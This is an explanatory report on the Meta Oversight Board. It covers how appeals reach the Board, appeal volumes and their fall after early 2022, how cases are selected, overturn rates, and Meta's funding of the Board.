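# The Oversight Board's annual reports: appeals received, cases chosen and Meta's responses

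## What the Board reviews and what it reports

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its members are outside experts, including law professors, journalists and former judges, and Meta funds it. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and it publishes its reasons. By the end of 2024, users had sent it about 3.4 million requests for review, and it had published about 150 decisions.

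Meta, then called Facebook, proposed the Oversight Board in November 2018, when Facebook and Instagram had more than two billion users. The Board's five-year retrospective, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, traces the idea to an acknowledgement inside the company that groups of executives should not make such consequential decisions about speech on their own. This is the Board's account of its funder's motives, and it is less certain than the dates. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* dates the charter to September 2019, the first appeals to 22 October 2020 and the first five decisions to 28 January 2021.

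Meta funds the Board through a trust that it cannot revoke. It put in $130 million in 2019 and announced another $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and a further $30 million in 2024 covers operations through 2027. Meta appoints the trustees, but it has no contract with Board members and cannot remove them.

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules or to the way Meta enforces them. These recommendations can change the rules for billions of users, but they are not binding. Meta has to answer them in public and may refuse. The same is true of policy advisory opinions, which the Board writes when Meta asks for guidance on a general question. The Board reports that Meta carried out 100% of its decisions up to the end of 2021, but this figure covers only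 the rulings in 20 cases, which Meta had already promised to follow.

### The path of an appeal

A user whose post Meta has removed must first ask Meta to review the decision. If Meta stands by the removal and the type of post is eligible, Meta issues a reference number, and the user has 15 days to appeal on the Board's website and explain why Meta was wrong. The Board's reports also call an appeal a "case submitted". This term can mislead, because the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) define a case as any appeal that reaches the Board, whether or not the Board decides to hear it.

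The Case Selection Committee, a rotating group of Board members, picks the few cases that the Board will hear. The committee tries for consensus, but the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024) requires only a simple majority. Meta can also submit cases, known as Meta referrals, which the Board may decline.

Each chosen case goes to a panel of five members, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board announces the case and invites public comments but does not name the panelists. The panel reads the user's statement, Meta's history of the case and Meta's reasons, and it can ask the company further questions. Meta may decline to answer on several grounds, including legal privilege, privacy and its own view that the Board does not reasonably need the information. The panel then assesses Meta's decision against the company's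 content policies, its stated values and international human rights standards, and all five members must vote.

The draft next goes to the whole Board. For the 2021 decisions, a majority of all members had to approve the draft before publication. The June 2025 bylaws are worded more loosely. They let any member comment on the draft and let a majority send the case to a new panel. They also exempt the Board's two faster kinds of ruling from a full-board vote, which implies that ordinary decisions still require one.

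After the Board publishes a decision, Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post. It also has to look for identical posts in a parallel context and act on them if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta has a separate deadline of 60 days to reply publicly to any recommendations.

Some of these deadlines have moved since the Board's first full year.

| Stage | Procedure for the 2021 decisions | Bylaws of June 2025 |
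|---|---|---|
| User applies to the Board | 15 days from Meta's final decision | 15 days from Meta's final decision |
| Committee selects the case | No separate limit in the 2021 report | 90 days from the appeal, longer in exceptional circumstances |
| Board decides | 90 days from assignment to a panel, including the time Meta takes to comply | A target of 90 days from the announcement of the case |
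| Meta carries out the ruling | 7 days | 7 days |
| Meta answers recommendations | 30 days | 60 days |

The longer time for answering recommendations was already in force when the Board published its 2021 report. The 90-day limit at first ran from Facebook's own decision on the post. In March 2021 the Board changed it to run from when the Board takes up a case, according to Reuters' *Facebook Oversight Board changes timeline rules for action on case appeals* (2021). At that time the limit covered both the ruling and Meta's compliance, with an exception for unusual circumstances. Under the current text, the Board "will aim" to meet the limit, which covers only the ruling.

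Together, the present time limits allow up to 202 days between Meta telling the user its final decision and the post being restored, plus any gap between a case's selection and its announcement. The early cases took less time. In its first transparency reports, the Oversight Board said it took an average of 74 days to decide a case and for Facebook to act on the decision, across the 11 cases decided by June 2021.

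The Board calls the result of this process a standard decision. Since 2023 it has also issued summary and expedited decisions. Summary decisions are short rulings on cases in which Meta reversed itself after the Board selected them. Expedited decisions are for urgent situations, and the Board must finish them within 30 days. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* treats all three types as binding. A yearly total of "decisions" therefore combines full reviews with much less extensive ones.

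### What users can appeal

Before the Oversight Board launched, Facebook (2020) explained that cases would at first concern only content that the company had taken down. Users could not appeal to the Board to remove someone else's post until 13 April 2021. Some of the Board's published breakdowns, including the 2024 figures by policy, still cover only appeals to restore content.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, became eligible for appeals later. Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board* listed it by April 2024, and that year the Board issued its first decision on a Threads post, in a case about statements on the Japanese prime minister. Users can appeal decisions on posts, photos, videos, comments and shares across the three services.

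The Board's bylaws exclude from review Marketplace listings, fundraisers, Facebook Dating, private messages, spam and everything on WhatsApp and Messenger. They also exclude decisions that Meta makes on intellectual property reports or under a legal obligation. Groups, pages, events and advertisements have been listed as future additions for years, and Meta's *further asked questions* still lists them that way. Meta issues no reference number for ineligible content, so complaints about any of these never enter the appeal totals.

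Meta also has the main say over which user appeals the Board can review. It can amend the bylaws' article on user appeals after consulting the Board, as long as the trustees who help manage the Board's operating company consent.

### Account bans

The largest gap is that people who lose their whole account can't appeal, because a user needs an active account and has to be able to log in to it. The Board said in its 2021 annual report that it was already in talks with Meta about reviewing decisions on accounts. By then it had ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's account, but Facebook had referred that case itself.

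In December 2025 the Board announced a 2026 pilot on account-level penalties, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. The case followed on 20 January 2026. Meta also referred this case, which concerned a widely followed Instagram account and five of its posts, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board gave each post its own case number, so the single ban appears as five cases.

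The account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of the posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third used abusive language to accuse her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The other two, which Meta offered as typical of the account, contained an anti-gay slur against politicians and an allegation that a couple, said to belong to a religious minority, had sex in public. Meta banned the account only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew.

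On 4 June 2026 the Board upheld the ban because of the threats. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, it criticised Meta for leaving the journalist exposed by failing to review two clear threats promptly. It also found that Meta gave account holders poor notice of what leads to a ban and had no penalty for grave violations between ordinary strikes and permanent removal. The decision came 135 days after the announcement, a month and a half past the Board's target.

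The accounts pilot did not give users a right to appeal a ban. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, written the week of the decision, Board member McConnell said the Board still lacked the authority to take up account bans because this first case was only a trial. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) is easier to misread, because it lists the pilot under a heading about "account appealability" even though only Meta had brought an account to the Board.

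As of early December 2026, banned users do not seem to have a route to the Board, though a newer case could also be misread as evidence of one. On 2 December 2026 the Board took up the ban of an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and whose name contained a racial slur. The Oversight Board's announcement, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), is labelled "User Appeal", but according to its text, Meta referred the case and the user never appealed the ban. The case does take the Board further from its usual work, since the account had posted nothing except the profile picture.

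### The reports

The Board published its first three quarterly transparency reports in a single document on 21 October 2021, covering the last quarter of 2020 and the first two of 2021. The document broke down appeals by quarter, region and policy, and gave the number of shortlisted cases in which Facebook had admitted a mistake. Facebook had answered 130 of the Board's 156 questions, partly answered 12 and declined 14. The document also contained a special report on cross-check, Facebook's separate review system for high-profile users, in which the Board found that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" with it.

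The Oversight Board originally announced that it would publish a report after every quarter and an annual report that assessed Facebook's follow-through more fully. It later dropped the quarterly reports, and it now commits only to annual ones on *Assessing Impact in Our Transparency Reports*, the page that houses the old reports. It has published four annual reports so far, for 2021 to 2024, and the first also covers the period from October 2020.

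The Board's annual reports have become much thinner. The 2021 report runs to about 70 pages, plus an annex on Meta's responses to the recommendations. It reports that Meta conceded error in 51 of 130 shortlisted cases, and it has a section on the Board's questions, 94% of which Meta answered in the final quarter. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022* is nearly as long. It keeps a section on the cases that the selection committee considered and reports 32 reversals among them, but its table of contents no longer has an entry for the questions.

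The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* has 11 numbered pages. Three present data on how recommendations have affected users, and one gives the status of every recommendation by category, with the change since the 2023 report. One page covers appeals, with a total and breakdowns by region, platform and policy. The report no longer gives the number of shortlisted cases or the number of questions the Board asked. In 2021 the Board also included its questions in individual decisions, so a reader could perhaps reconstruct the question count from those. The number of shortlisted cases is harder to reconstruct because most of them never lead to a published ruling.

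The 2024 report also falls short of the Board's bylaws. These require each annual report to analyse how the decisions dealt with the human rights at stake, and to report how promptly Meta carried out decisions and answered recommendations. The 2024 report has no figures on Meta's timeliness and, unlike the 2021 and 2022 reports, no section on human rights norms.

Two other sources supplement the Board's annual reports. The five-year retrospective of December 2025 is less precise than those reports. It dates the Board's first selection of cases to October 2020, the month appeals opened, while the 2021 report gives 1 December. Meta also publishes its own reports on the cases it has referred and its progress on recommendations. These were also quarterly until Meta and the Board agreed to make them twice-yearly. Meta said the reason was the limited time of the teams doing the work.

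The Board released its 2024 report on 27 August 2025 (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, 2025). It appears not to have released a 2025 report by early December 2026, and the bylaws set no date for one. The latest full-year figures for appeals and decisions are therefore from 2024. The figures on recommendations are more recent. The Board updated its table to 18 August 2025, and Meta's latest report, from March 2026, counts the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

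## How many appeals arrive, and from where

The Board had received 3.4 million appeals by the end of 2024, more than two-thirds of them in 2021 and 2022. The first three totals below come from the Board's 2022 report, and the other two come from its *2023 Annual Report* and its report for 2024.

| Period | Cases submitted | Average per day | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October to December 2020 | 114,428 | 1,612 | n/a |
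| 2021 | 1,037,753 | 2,843 | n/a |
| 2022 | 1,290,942 | 3,537 | +24% |
| 2023 | 398,597 | 1,092 | −69% |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 1,525 | +40% |
| All | 3,399,955 | | |

Some of these totals include cases that Meta referred. Meta made 115 referrals over the whole period, about one for every 30,000 appeals, so they barely affect the totals. They probably explain some tiny mismatches between reports, such as the last quarter of 2021 appearing as both 288,444 and 288,440.

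The totals are also approximate. In its 2021 report, the Oversight Board warned that staff had sometimes counted cases by hand because of limits in its case management software, and that some breakdowns might be based on samples. It asked readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

The 2024 report gives that year's increase over 2023 as 33%, but the published totals give 40%. A 33% rise would require a 2023 total of about 420,000, some 21,000 more than the Board had reported. Meta's referrals are too few to account for the difference, with 39 in 2023 and eight in 2024. The Board may have revised its 2023 figure without publishing the new one, but the 2024 report contains no explanation.

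### The fall after early 2022

The yearly totals suggest that appeals collapsed in 2023. The quarterly figures show that the decline began in the spring of 2022.

| Quarter | Appeals | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 (from 22 October) | 114,428 | n/a |
| Q1 2021 | 202,740 | +77% |
| Q2 2021 | 207,244 | +2% |
| Q3 2021 | 339,325 | +64% |
| Q4 2021 | 288,444 | −15% |
| Q1 2022 | 479,649 | +66% |
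| Q2 2022 | about 347,000 | −28% |
| Q3 2022 | 270,843 | −22% |
| Q4 2022 | 193,137 | −29% |
| Q1 2023 | 142,759 | −26% |
| Q2 2023 | nearly 100,000 | about −30% |
| Q3 and Q4 2023 together | about 156,000 | n/a |

The peak figure comes from the Oversight Board's *Q1 2022 transparency report*, and the next two come from the Board's announcements for the second and third quarters. The last row is the 2023 total minus the first two quarters. It averages about 78,000 appeals a quarter, less than a fifth of the peak.

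Because so many appeals arrived early in 2022, the year's total was 24% higher than 2021's. But by the last quarter, appeals were a third lower than a year earlier. If they had stayed at that level, the 2023 total would have been about 773,000, or 40% below 2022's. More than half of the apparent drop in 2023 had therefore happened before the year began.

The Board's main reports give no reason for the fall. The *Q1 2023 transparency report* records the 26% drop without comment. The announcement of the *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* gives no cause, and the announcement of the *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) omits the number of appeals. The 2023 annual report compares that year's regional shares with those for 2022 but does not mention that the total fell by more than two-thirds.

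The Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* mentions a fault in the appeals system that lasted only from 30 September to 2 October 2022. The fault delayed some appeals until the following week, so it can't explain a decline that lasted more than a year.

The breakdowns in the quarterly reports narrow down where the fall happened. Applying their percentages to the totals gives these approximate numbers for the first quarters of 2022 and 2023:

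| Appeals | Q1 2022 | Q1 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Facebook posts | 476,000 | 116,000 | −76% |
| About Instagram posts | 4,000 | 27,000 | about seven times as many |
| To restore a post | 451,000 | 124,000 | −72% |
| To remove a post | 29,000 | 19,000 | −36% |
| To restore, violence and incitement | 198,000 | 46,000 | −77% |
| To restore, hate speech | 104,000 | 24,000 | −77% |
| To restore, bullying and harassment | 95,000 | 14,000 | −86% |
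| To restore, adult nudity and sexual activity | 23,000 | 17,000 | about −25% |

The whole fall was on Facebook, and nearly all of it was in appeals to restore posts. Appeals from Instagram rose at the same time, so users in general probably hadn't lost interest in the Board. Appeals under each of the three rules that drew the most appeals fell by more than three-quarters, so a change to a single rule didn't cause the fall either. Meta may have removed fewer Facebook posts, offered the appeal to fewer Facebook users or made it harder to find, but the Board's figures don't show which of these happened.

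The way Meta presents the option to appeal can greatly affect how many appeals the Board receives. The Board attributed a 64% rise in the third quarter of 2021 to improved access through Facebook's mobile app and to its own higher profile. Similar improvements may have increased appeals in 2024. The Board said in *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* that it had recently worked with Meta to make the appeals process "more intuitive", but it did not say how many extra appeals this had brought.

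Instagram's share of appeals was about 1% in every quarter up to early 2022. It rose to 10% by the end of that year and was 22% in both 2023 and 2024. The reports don't explain this rise. Because it was so sudden, a change in how Instagram offered the appeal seems a more likely cause than an increase in the number of users with complaints, but the Board has not confirmed this. Facebook still accounted for 77% of appeals in 2024. Threads, which the Board began to cover in February 2024, accounted for 1%.

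### Why appeals do not measure errors

An appeal shows that a user disagreed with Meta, but the user may be wrong. A rise or fall in the number of appeals also doesn't show whether Meta's decisions are getting worse or better. Appeals will probably rise if Meta removes twice as many posts with the same accuracy, and they will fall if Meta stops telling people about the Board, even if its accuracy gets worse.

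The rules that Meta enforces most are not always the ones that people appeal about most. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Meta acted on more posts under its adult nudity and sexual activity rule than under any other rule in the Board's comparison. That rule accounted for no more than 7.2% of appeals to the Board to restore content. Bullying and harassment was not among the three rules that Meta enforced most, yet it led to the most appeals to the Board, at 32.6%. People whose posts Meta removes for nudity may be less likely to think that Meta was wrong, or less willing to appeal.

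Most people who appeal to Meta over a removal never take their case to the Board. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals. In all of 2024, the Board received fewer than 100,000 appeals to restore posts removed under the same rule. Some users presumably won their appeal to Meta and had no reason to go further. The Board's reports don't show how many lost, how many of those received a reference number, or how many then gave up.

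In late 2022 the Board discovered that Meta had not offered users an appeal to the Board in certain escalated cases, even though the bylaws made them eligible. Meta's own specialist teams decide escalated cases, while outside contractors review most posts. The Board made the discovery while preparing its opinion on cross-check and a decision about drill music on Instagram. The drill music case, which involved police requests to remove content, had reached the Board only because Meta referred it.

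Meta replied in January 2023 that users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and India would soon be able to appeal eligible escalated decisions, first to Meta and then to the Board. For users elsewhere, it planned a way to take removals straight to the Board when Meta offered no internal appeal. It hoped to have this ready by the second half of 2023. The Board's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 do not cover the subject again, so they don't show whether Meta carried out these plans.

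The totals up to 2022 leave out an unknown number of appeals. That number may have been small compared with a million appeals a year, but the omission matters because specialist teams handle some of the removals most important to an outside reviewer, including some that follow police requests.

### Regions

The United States and Canada accounted for almost half of all appeals in the Board's first two years, and for a third by 2024.

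| Region selected by the user | October 2020 to December 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 49% | 47% | 38% | 33% |
| Europe | 20% | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 14% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 9% | 13% | 12% | 14% |
| Central and South Asia | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
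| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Users select the region themselves. The appeal form has a "countries affected" field, where they can choose more than one country. If the regional figures are based on this field, an appeal from a user in Germany about a post on Iran could count towards the Middle East. Staff can correct a user's choice, but the Board's assignment of countries to regions is not entirely consistent. In its list of cases under consideration in early 2023, it put Iran in both Central and South Asia and the Middle East and North Africa.

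A region's share of appeals can also rise while its number of appeals falls. The Middle East and North Africa's share rose from 2% in 2022 to 5% in 2023, but its appeals fell from about 26,000 (2% of 1,290,942) to about 20,000 (5% of 398,597). Its share rose because appeals from the United States and Canada fell much faster, from about 607,000 to 151,000.

This result is uncertain because the Board rounds its percentages. The 2% reported for 2022 could mean 19,000 to 32,000 appeals, and the 5% reported for 2023 could mean 18,000 to 22,000. The number of appeals from the region probably fell, but it could have risen slightly. It could not have more than doubled, even though the rounded share did.

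The Board's 2023 report called the larger shares of appeals from Central and South Asia and from the Middle East and North Africa "encouraging", but the estimated number from Central and South Asia had fallen from about 39,000 to 20,000. The 2024 estimates are better evidence of growth, rising to about 39,000 for Central and South Asia and 33,000 for the Middle East and North Africa. About four-fifths of that year's increase in appeals came from outside the United States and Canada.

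The Board has acknowledged that the regional shares of appeals don't reflect where Meta's users live or where its moderation goes wrong. In its 2021 report, it noted that only six of the 20 countries with the most Facebook users in 2019 were in Europe or North America. India had more Facebook and Instagram users than any other country, but all of Central and South Asia supplied just 2% of appeals. The Board suggested that many people outside Europe and North America might not know they could appeal. It also thought that users in Asia, Africa and the Middle East probably had more problems with Meta's platforms than users elsewhere, partly because it doubted that Meta had invested enough in moderating languages other than English.

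In response, the Board promised more outreach outside the United States and Europe in 2023. For 2024 it planned advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for users in particular countries, and events in Asia, Africa and South America. The shares of appeals from Africa, Asia and the Middle East rose that year, while Latin America's share stayed at 12%. The Board has published nothing that links the rise to its campaign.

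### Types of appeal and the rules involved

In 2022, 92% of appeals to the Board were requests to restore a post and 8% were requests to remove someone else's. The share of appeals to remove posts had risen to 13% by the first quarter of 2023, mainly because appeals to restore posts were falling faster. The annual reports for 2023 and 2024 no longer give this split.

The annual breakdown of appeals by rule leaves out appeals to remove posts, because Meta has found no violation in a post it leaves up. The quarterly reports grouped these appeals by the rule the user selected. In the last quarter of 2022, these users most often selected hate speech (27%) and bullying and harassment (24%).

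The rule most often at issue in appeals to restore posts has changed several times. Hate speech accounted for 47% of these appeals in the last quarter of 2020 and 25% a year later, although the estimated number of hate speech appeals rose from about 54,000 to 68,000. The share involving the rule on violence and incitement rose from 9% at the end of 2020 to a high of 51% in the second quarter of 2022. That rule had the largest share for 2022 as a whole, at 46%, twice that of hate speech.

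Meta's enforcement may explain part of the rise in violence and incitement appeals. In its announcement for the first quarter of 2022, the Oversight Board noted that the number of posts Meta acted on under this rule had risen from 12.4 million to 21.7 million in one quarter. That is a 75% increase, but appeals to restore such posts grew faster, to about two and a half times their previous number. So either a larger share of the affected users objected, or more of them took their objections to the Board.

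The rules at issue in appeals also vary by region. In the first quarter of 2023, the rule on violence and incitement was the most common in appeals to restore posts from the United States and Canada. The hate speech rule was the most common in Europe and Latin America, and the rule on dangerous individuals and organizations was the most common in the Middle East and North Africa. A change in the regions' shares of appeals can therefore change the worldwide figures for each rule, even if Meta's enforcement stays the same.

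By 2024, bullying and harassment had become the largest category of appeals to restore posts, at 22.3%. Adult nudity, violence and incitement, and hateful conduct (Meta's new name for hate speech) each accounted for between 16% and 18%, followed by restricted goods and services at 7.4%. Bullying's share had more than doubled from below 10% in late 2022. It also became the largest category partly because appeals about violence and incitement fell from roughly 546,000 in 2022 to fewer than 100,000 in 2024.

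## How the Board chooses cases, and how few it decides

The Board hears very few of the appeals it receives. In the first quarter of 2022, when appeals peaked, users submitted nearly 480,000, and the Board's staff sent 29 of them to the committee that selects cases.

### From appeal to selected case

The Case Selection Committee first sets criteria for the cases it wants. A staff group, the Case Selection Team, then draws up a longlist of appeals that meet the criteria, and the committee votes on which of these to shortlist. Meta's lawyers check the shortlist and can exclude any case that the bylaws make ineligible. The committee makes its final choice from the remaining cases.

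The lawyers' check covers only eligibility, but in practice Meta also looks at each post again. If it finds its original decision was wrong, it restores or removes the post straight away, but the Board can still take the case. In one of its first decisions, about an Instagram post on breast cancer symptoms, the Board rejected Meta's argument that there was nothing left to decide because the company had already restored the post.

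The Oversight Board's report for early 2022 and its 2021 annual report give the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | October 2020 to December 2021 | First quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases submitted | 1,152,181 | 479,653 |
| Cases the committee considered | 278 | 29 |
| Cases shortlisted | 130 | 20 |
| Shortlisted cases in which Meta reversed itself | 51 | 14 |
| Decisions published | 20 | 2 |

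The three middle figures for 2022 leave out cases Meta referred. Each row counts what happened during the period, so a column doesn't follow one group of appeals from start to finish. For example, the two decisions published in early 2022 came from cases the Board had taken up in October 2021. The Board announced three new cases that quarter, two from users and one from Meta.

The Board says it looks for "challenging and consequential questions" from a range of regions and subjects. In its 2021 report, it said it had favoured cases that could affect many users, mattered to public debate or raised important questions about Meta's policies. Its committees had also looked for particular problems, such as automated moderation in countries where users reported that nobody had reviewed their posts in the original language.

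These criteria produced a longlist with a very different mix of cases from the appeals. In the first quarter of 2022, the rule on violence and incitement accounted for 44% of appeals to restore posts but none of the longlisted cases. The rule on dangerous individuals and organizations accounted for 4% of those appeals but a third of the longlisted cases about removed posts. Appeals to remove someone else's post made up 6% of all appeals but 11 of the 29 longlisted cases. The United States and Canada accounted for 45% of appeals but only three of the longlisted cases.

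The quarterly report doesn't describe how the staff narrowed 480,000 appeals to 29, so an outsider can't tell how many appeals anyone read. The Board also lacked access to CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking how posts spread, and spent eight months in late 2021 and early 2022 trying to get it, partly to help select cases.

The Board has decided a far larger share of Meta's referrals than of users' appeals. By the end of 2022, Meta had referred 68 cases and the Board had decided nine of them, or about one in eight. Over the same period, it decided 23 of the 2.4 million user appeals, or about one in 106,000.

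The Board has to drop a few cases even after the committee has chosen them. In December 2020 it had to drop a case about a post on tweets by Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister of Malaysia, because the user deleted the post soon after the Board announced the case. In 2021 it had to drop two more, one about the origins of COVID-19 and one about misgendering, because Meta removed the pages that hosted the posts. Both pages had accumulated too many "strikes", Meta's penalties for breaking its rules.

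### The strategic priorities

Since October 2022 the Board has also published a list of seven themes that guide its choice of cases. The current version, in the Oversight Board's *Strategic Priorities*, differs from the original.

| October 2022 | Current list |
|---|---|
| Elections and civic space | Elections and civic space |
| Crisis and conflict situations | Crisis and conflict situations |
| Gender | Gender |
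| Hate speech against marginalized groups | Hate speech against marginalized groups |
| Government use of Meta's platforms | Government influence and pressure on social media platforms |
| Automated enforcement of policies and curation of content | Automation and AI |
| Treating users fairly | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | The rights and interests of young people |

The Board does not appear to have announced when it made the change. In November 2024, its website had an older version of *Strategic Priorities* that still included "Treating Users Fairly". By July 2026, the homepage linked to the new list at an address that includes the year 2026. The change probably came around the start of that year, when co-chair Paolo Carozza (2026) said in *What We're Working on Next* that the Board would focus on AI and young people because the technology industry was changing rapidly.

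That explains the additions but not why the Board dropped "Treating users fairly", which covered telling users which rule they had broken, letting them appeal and being open about strikes. The Board still addresses these subjects, though it no longer tells users that it is looking for cases about fair treatment. Carozza's plans include better ways for users to challenge decisions, and the 2026 account-ban case dealt with poor notice to account holders.

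The Board says its priorities reflect the most important issues in the appeals it receives, but it explains its new priority on young people by citing "rising interest globally" in teenagers' experiences online. The Board has published no figures on how many appeals raise this issue, so the priority may reflect public debate more than users' appeals.

Two decisions from September 2026 fit the priority on AI. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician and ordered Meta to remove it because it contained hate speech against refugees. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) covered both this decision and the second, which concerned deepfakes and the harassment of women. The first decision also fits the priority on hate speech,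 and the second fits the one on gender.

The Board's seven priorities are so broad that they rule out very little. In its 2022 annual report, the Board grouped that year's decisions under these priorities, although it had chosen most of the cases before adopting them.

### Decisions and appeals

The Board published 150 decisions from 2021 to 2024. The last column below shows the number of appeals per decision for each year, and the bottom row also includes the appeals from late 2020.

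| Year | Standard | Summary | Expedited | All decisions | Appeals per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 52,000 |
| 2022 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 108,000 |
| 2023 | 22 | 29 | 2 | 53 | 7,500 |
| 2024 | 32 | 31 | 2 | 65 | 8,600 |
| All | 86 | 60 | 4 | 150 | 22,700 |

Much of the Board's apparent 14-fold rise in productivity in 2023 came from the fall in appeals. If it had received as many appeals as in 2022, its 53 decisions would have amounted to one per 24,000 appeals. Summary decisions also made up more than half of the total. Without them, the Board issued one decision per 16,600 appeals in 2023 and one per 16,400 in 2024.

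Some decisions come from Meta's referrals, so the ratios don't give a user's chance of getting a decision. In 2022, five of the 12 decisions came from referrals. The other seven amount to one decision for every 184,000 user appeals. The annual reports for 2023 and 2024 don't give this split.

The decisions and appeals also come partly from different years. Six of the 20 decisions published in 2021 have case numbers from 2020, and two of the 12 published in 2022 have numbers from 2021. This delay affects the ratio for the whole period less than the ratio for any one year.

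It is also unclear what the Board counts as one decision. It sometimes rules on several posts in a single text, such as a 2025 "Multiple Case Decision" on three posts with symbols often used by hate groups. The 2024 report counts two expedited decisions, but its foreword describes "an expedited decision for cases" about violence after Venezuela's election. The Board therefore seems to count each post, at least in this instance, so it probably issued fewer than 65 separate rulings in 2024.

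### Overturn rates

The Board overturned Meta's original decision in 14 of 20 cases in 2021 (70%), 9 of 12 in 2022 (75%) and about 90% of 53 cases in 2023. The 2024 report doesn't give a rate.

None of these figures measures Meta's error rate, because the Board picks a few difficult or important cases from the appeals and referrals. Estimating the error rate would require a random sample of all Meta's decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Meta could decide nearly all posts correctly, and the Board could still overturn most of the decisions it selects.

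The Board can also overturn a decision that followed Meta's rules. It first did so in May 2021, in a case about protests in Russia supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Meta had applied its rules correctly when it removed the content, but the Board found the removal inconsistent with the company's human rights responsibilities. An overturned decision may therefore indicate a bad rule rather than a mistake in applying one.

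The jump to 90% in 2023 came mainly from summary decisions, which almost automatically count as overturned because Meta has already conceded. Ninety percent of 53 decisions is about 48. If those include all 29 summary decisions, the Board overturned Meta in about 19 of the other 24, or roughly 79%. Because the Board rounded its figure, the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 83%. The estimate is close to the 2022 rate, and the difference means little with so few cases, since one more or one fewer overturned decision in 2022 would have moved that year's rate by eight percentage points.

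Even the standard decisions include some cases in which Meta had already admitted a mistake. In 2022 the Board took up a newspaper's Facebook post reporting a Taliban announcement about reopening schools for women and girls. After the Board selected the case, Meta admitted an "enforcement error" and restored the post. The Board still overturned Meta's original decision, and the case is one of the nine in that year's total.

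Meta's reversals at the shortlist stage are better evidence that it makes mistakes, because Meta accepts that it was wrong. It reversed its decision in 51 of 130 shortlisted cases up to the end of 2021 (39%) and in 32 of 50 in 2022 (64%), according to the Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report*. The users in these cases had already appealed to Meta, which had not corrected the mistakes. The Board called the 2022 figure "concerning" but acknowledged that the sample was small and that it had deliberately looked for hard cases.

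The rise from 39% to 64% could mean that Meta's decisions got worse, that the committee got better at spotting mistakes, or that Meta became more willing to admit them. Since 2023 the Board has made many of these reversals public through summary decisions, but it no longer reports how many cases it shortlists, so later rates aren't available.

### The cost of so few rulings

If the Board's purpose is to give users redress, it does so for very few people at a high price. Meta followed its first $130 million in funding with $150 million over three years, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). At $50 million a year, the 118 decisions published in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $850,000 each. This is only a rough illustration, because the annual reports for those years contain no accounts and the money also paid for the Board's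 recommendations and policy advisory opinions.

Sources differ on the size of the next commitment. The Oversight Board's 2024 report described it as a $30 million contribution that would fund operations through 2027. But Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a blog post by the Board, put it at no less than $30 million a year for three years, or at least $90 million in total. The larger figure seems more likely unless the trust had a lot of money left over, because a total of $30 million would have meant only $10 million a year, a cut of four-fifths from the previous rate.

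In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and might end it after 2028. Meta had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and the Board's staff expected more layoffs. One option under discussion was for the Board's trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases, which would continue the fall from 39 referrals in 2023 to eight in 2024.

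On 28 May 2026 the Board announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028. Reuters reported that the amount was $13 million, less than half of what Meta had reportedly promised for each of the previous three years. The announcement doesn't contradict Platformer's report, which was about what would happen after 2028.

The Board answers the complaint about cost by saying that it chooses cases that expose wider problems. In its five-year retrospective, it said that each decision defends "not just one post but a principle". The 2021 report gives the example of a user in the United States who posted a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The user meant it as a criticism of Donald Trump's presidency, but Meta removed it under its rule on dangerous individuals and organizations. The Board had seen many similar removals of posts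 that didn't support the Nazis, so it used this case to ask Meta to define terms such as "praise" and "support" more clearly.

Choosing cases this way is reasonable if the aim is to change Meta's rules, though whether it works depends on what Meta does with the recommendations. It does less for users who want their own posts back, because a clearer rule may prevent future wrongful removals but doesn't give a ruling to the thousands who have already appealed over the same problem.

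The process has helped more users than the number of rulings suggests. By the end of 2022, Meta had reversed itself in 83 shortlisted cases, and the Board had overturned Meta in 23 decisions. Some cases fall into both groups, so the total is still fewer than 106 posts out of 2.4 million appeals.

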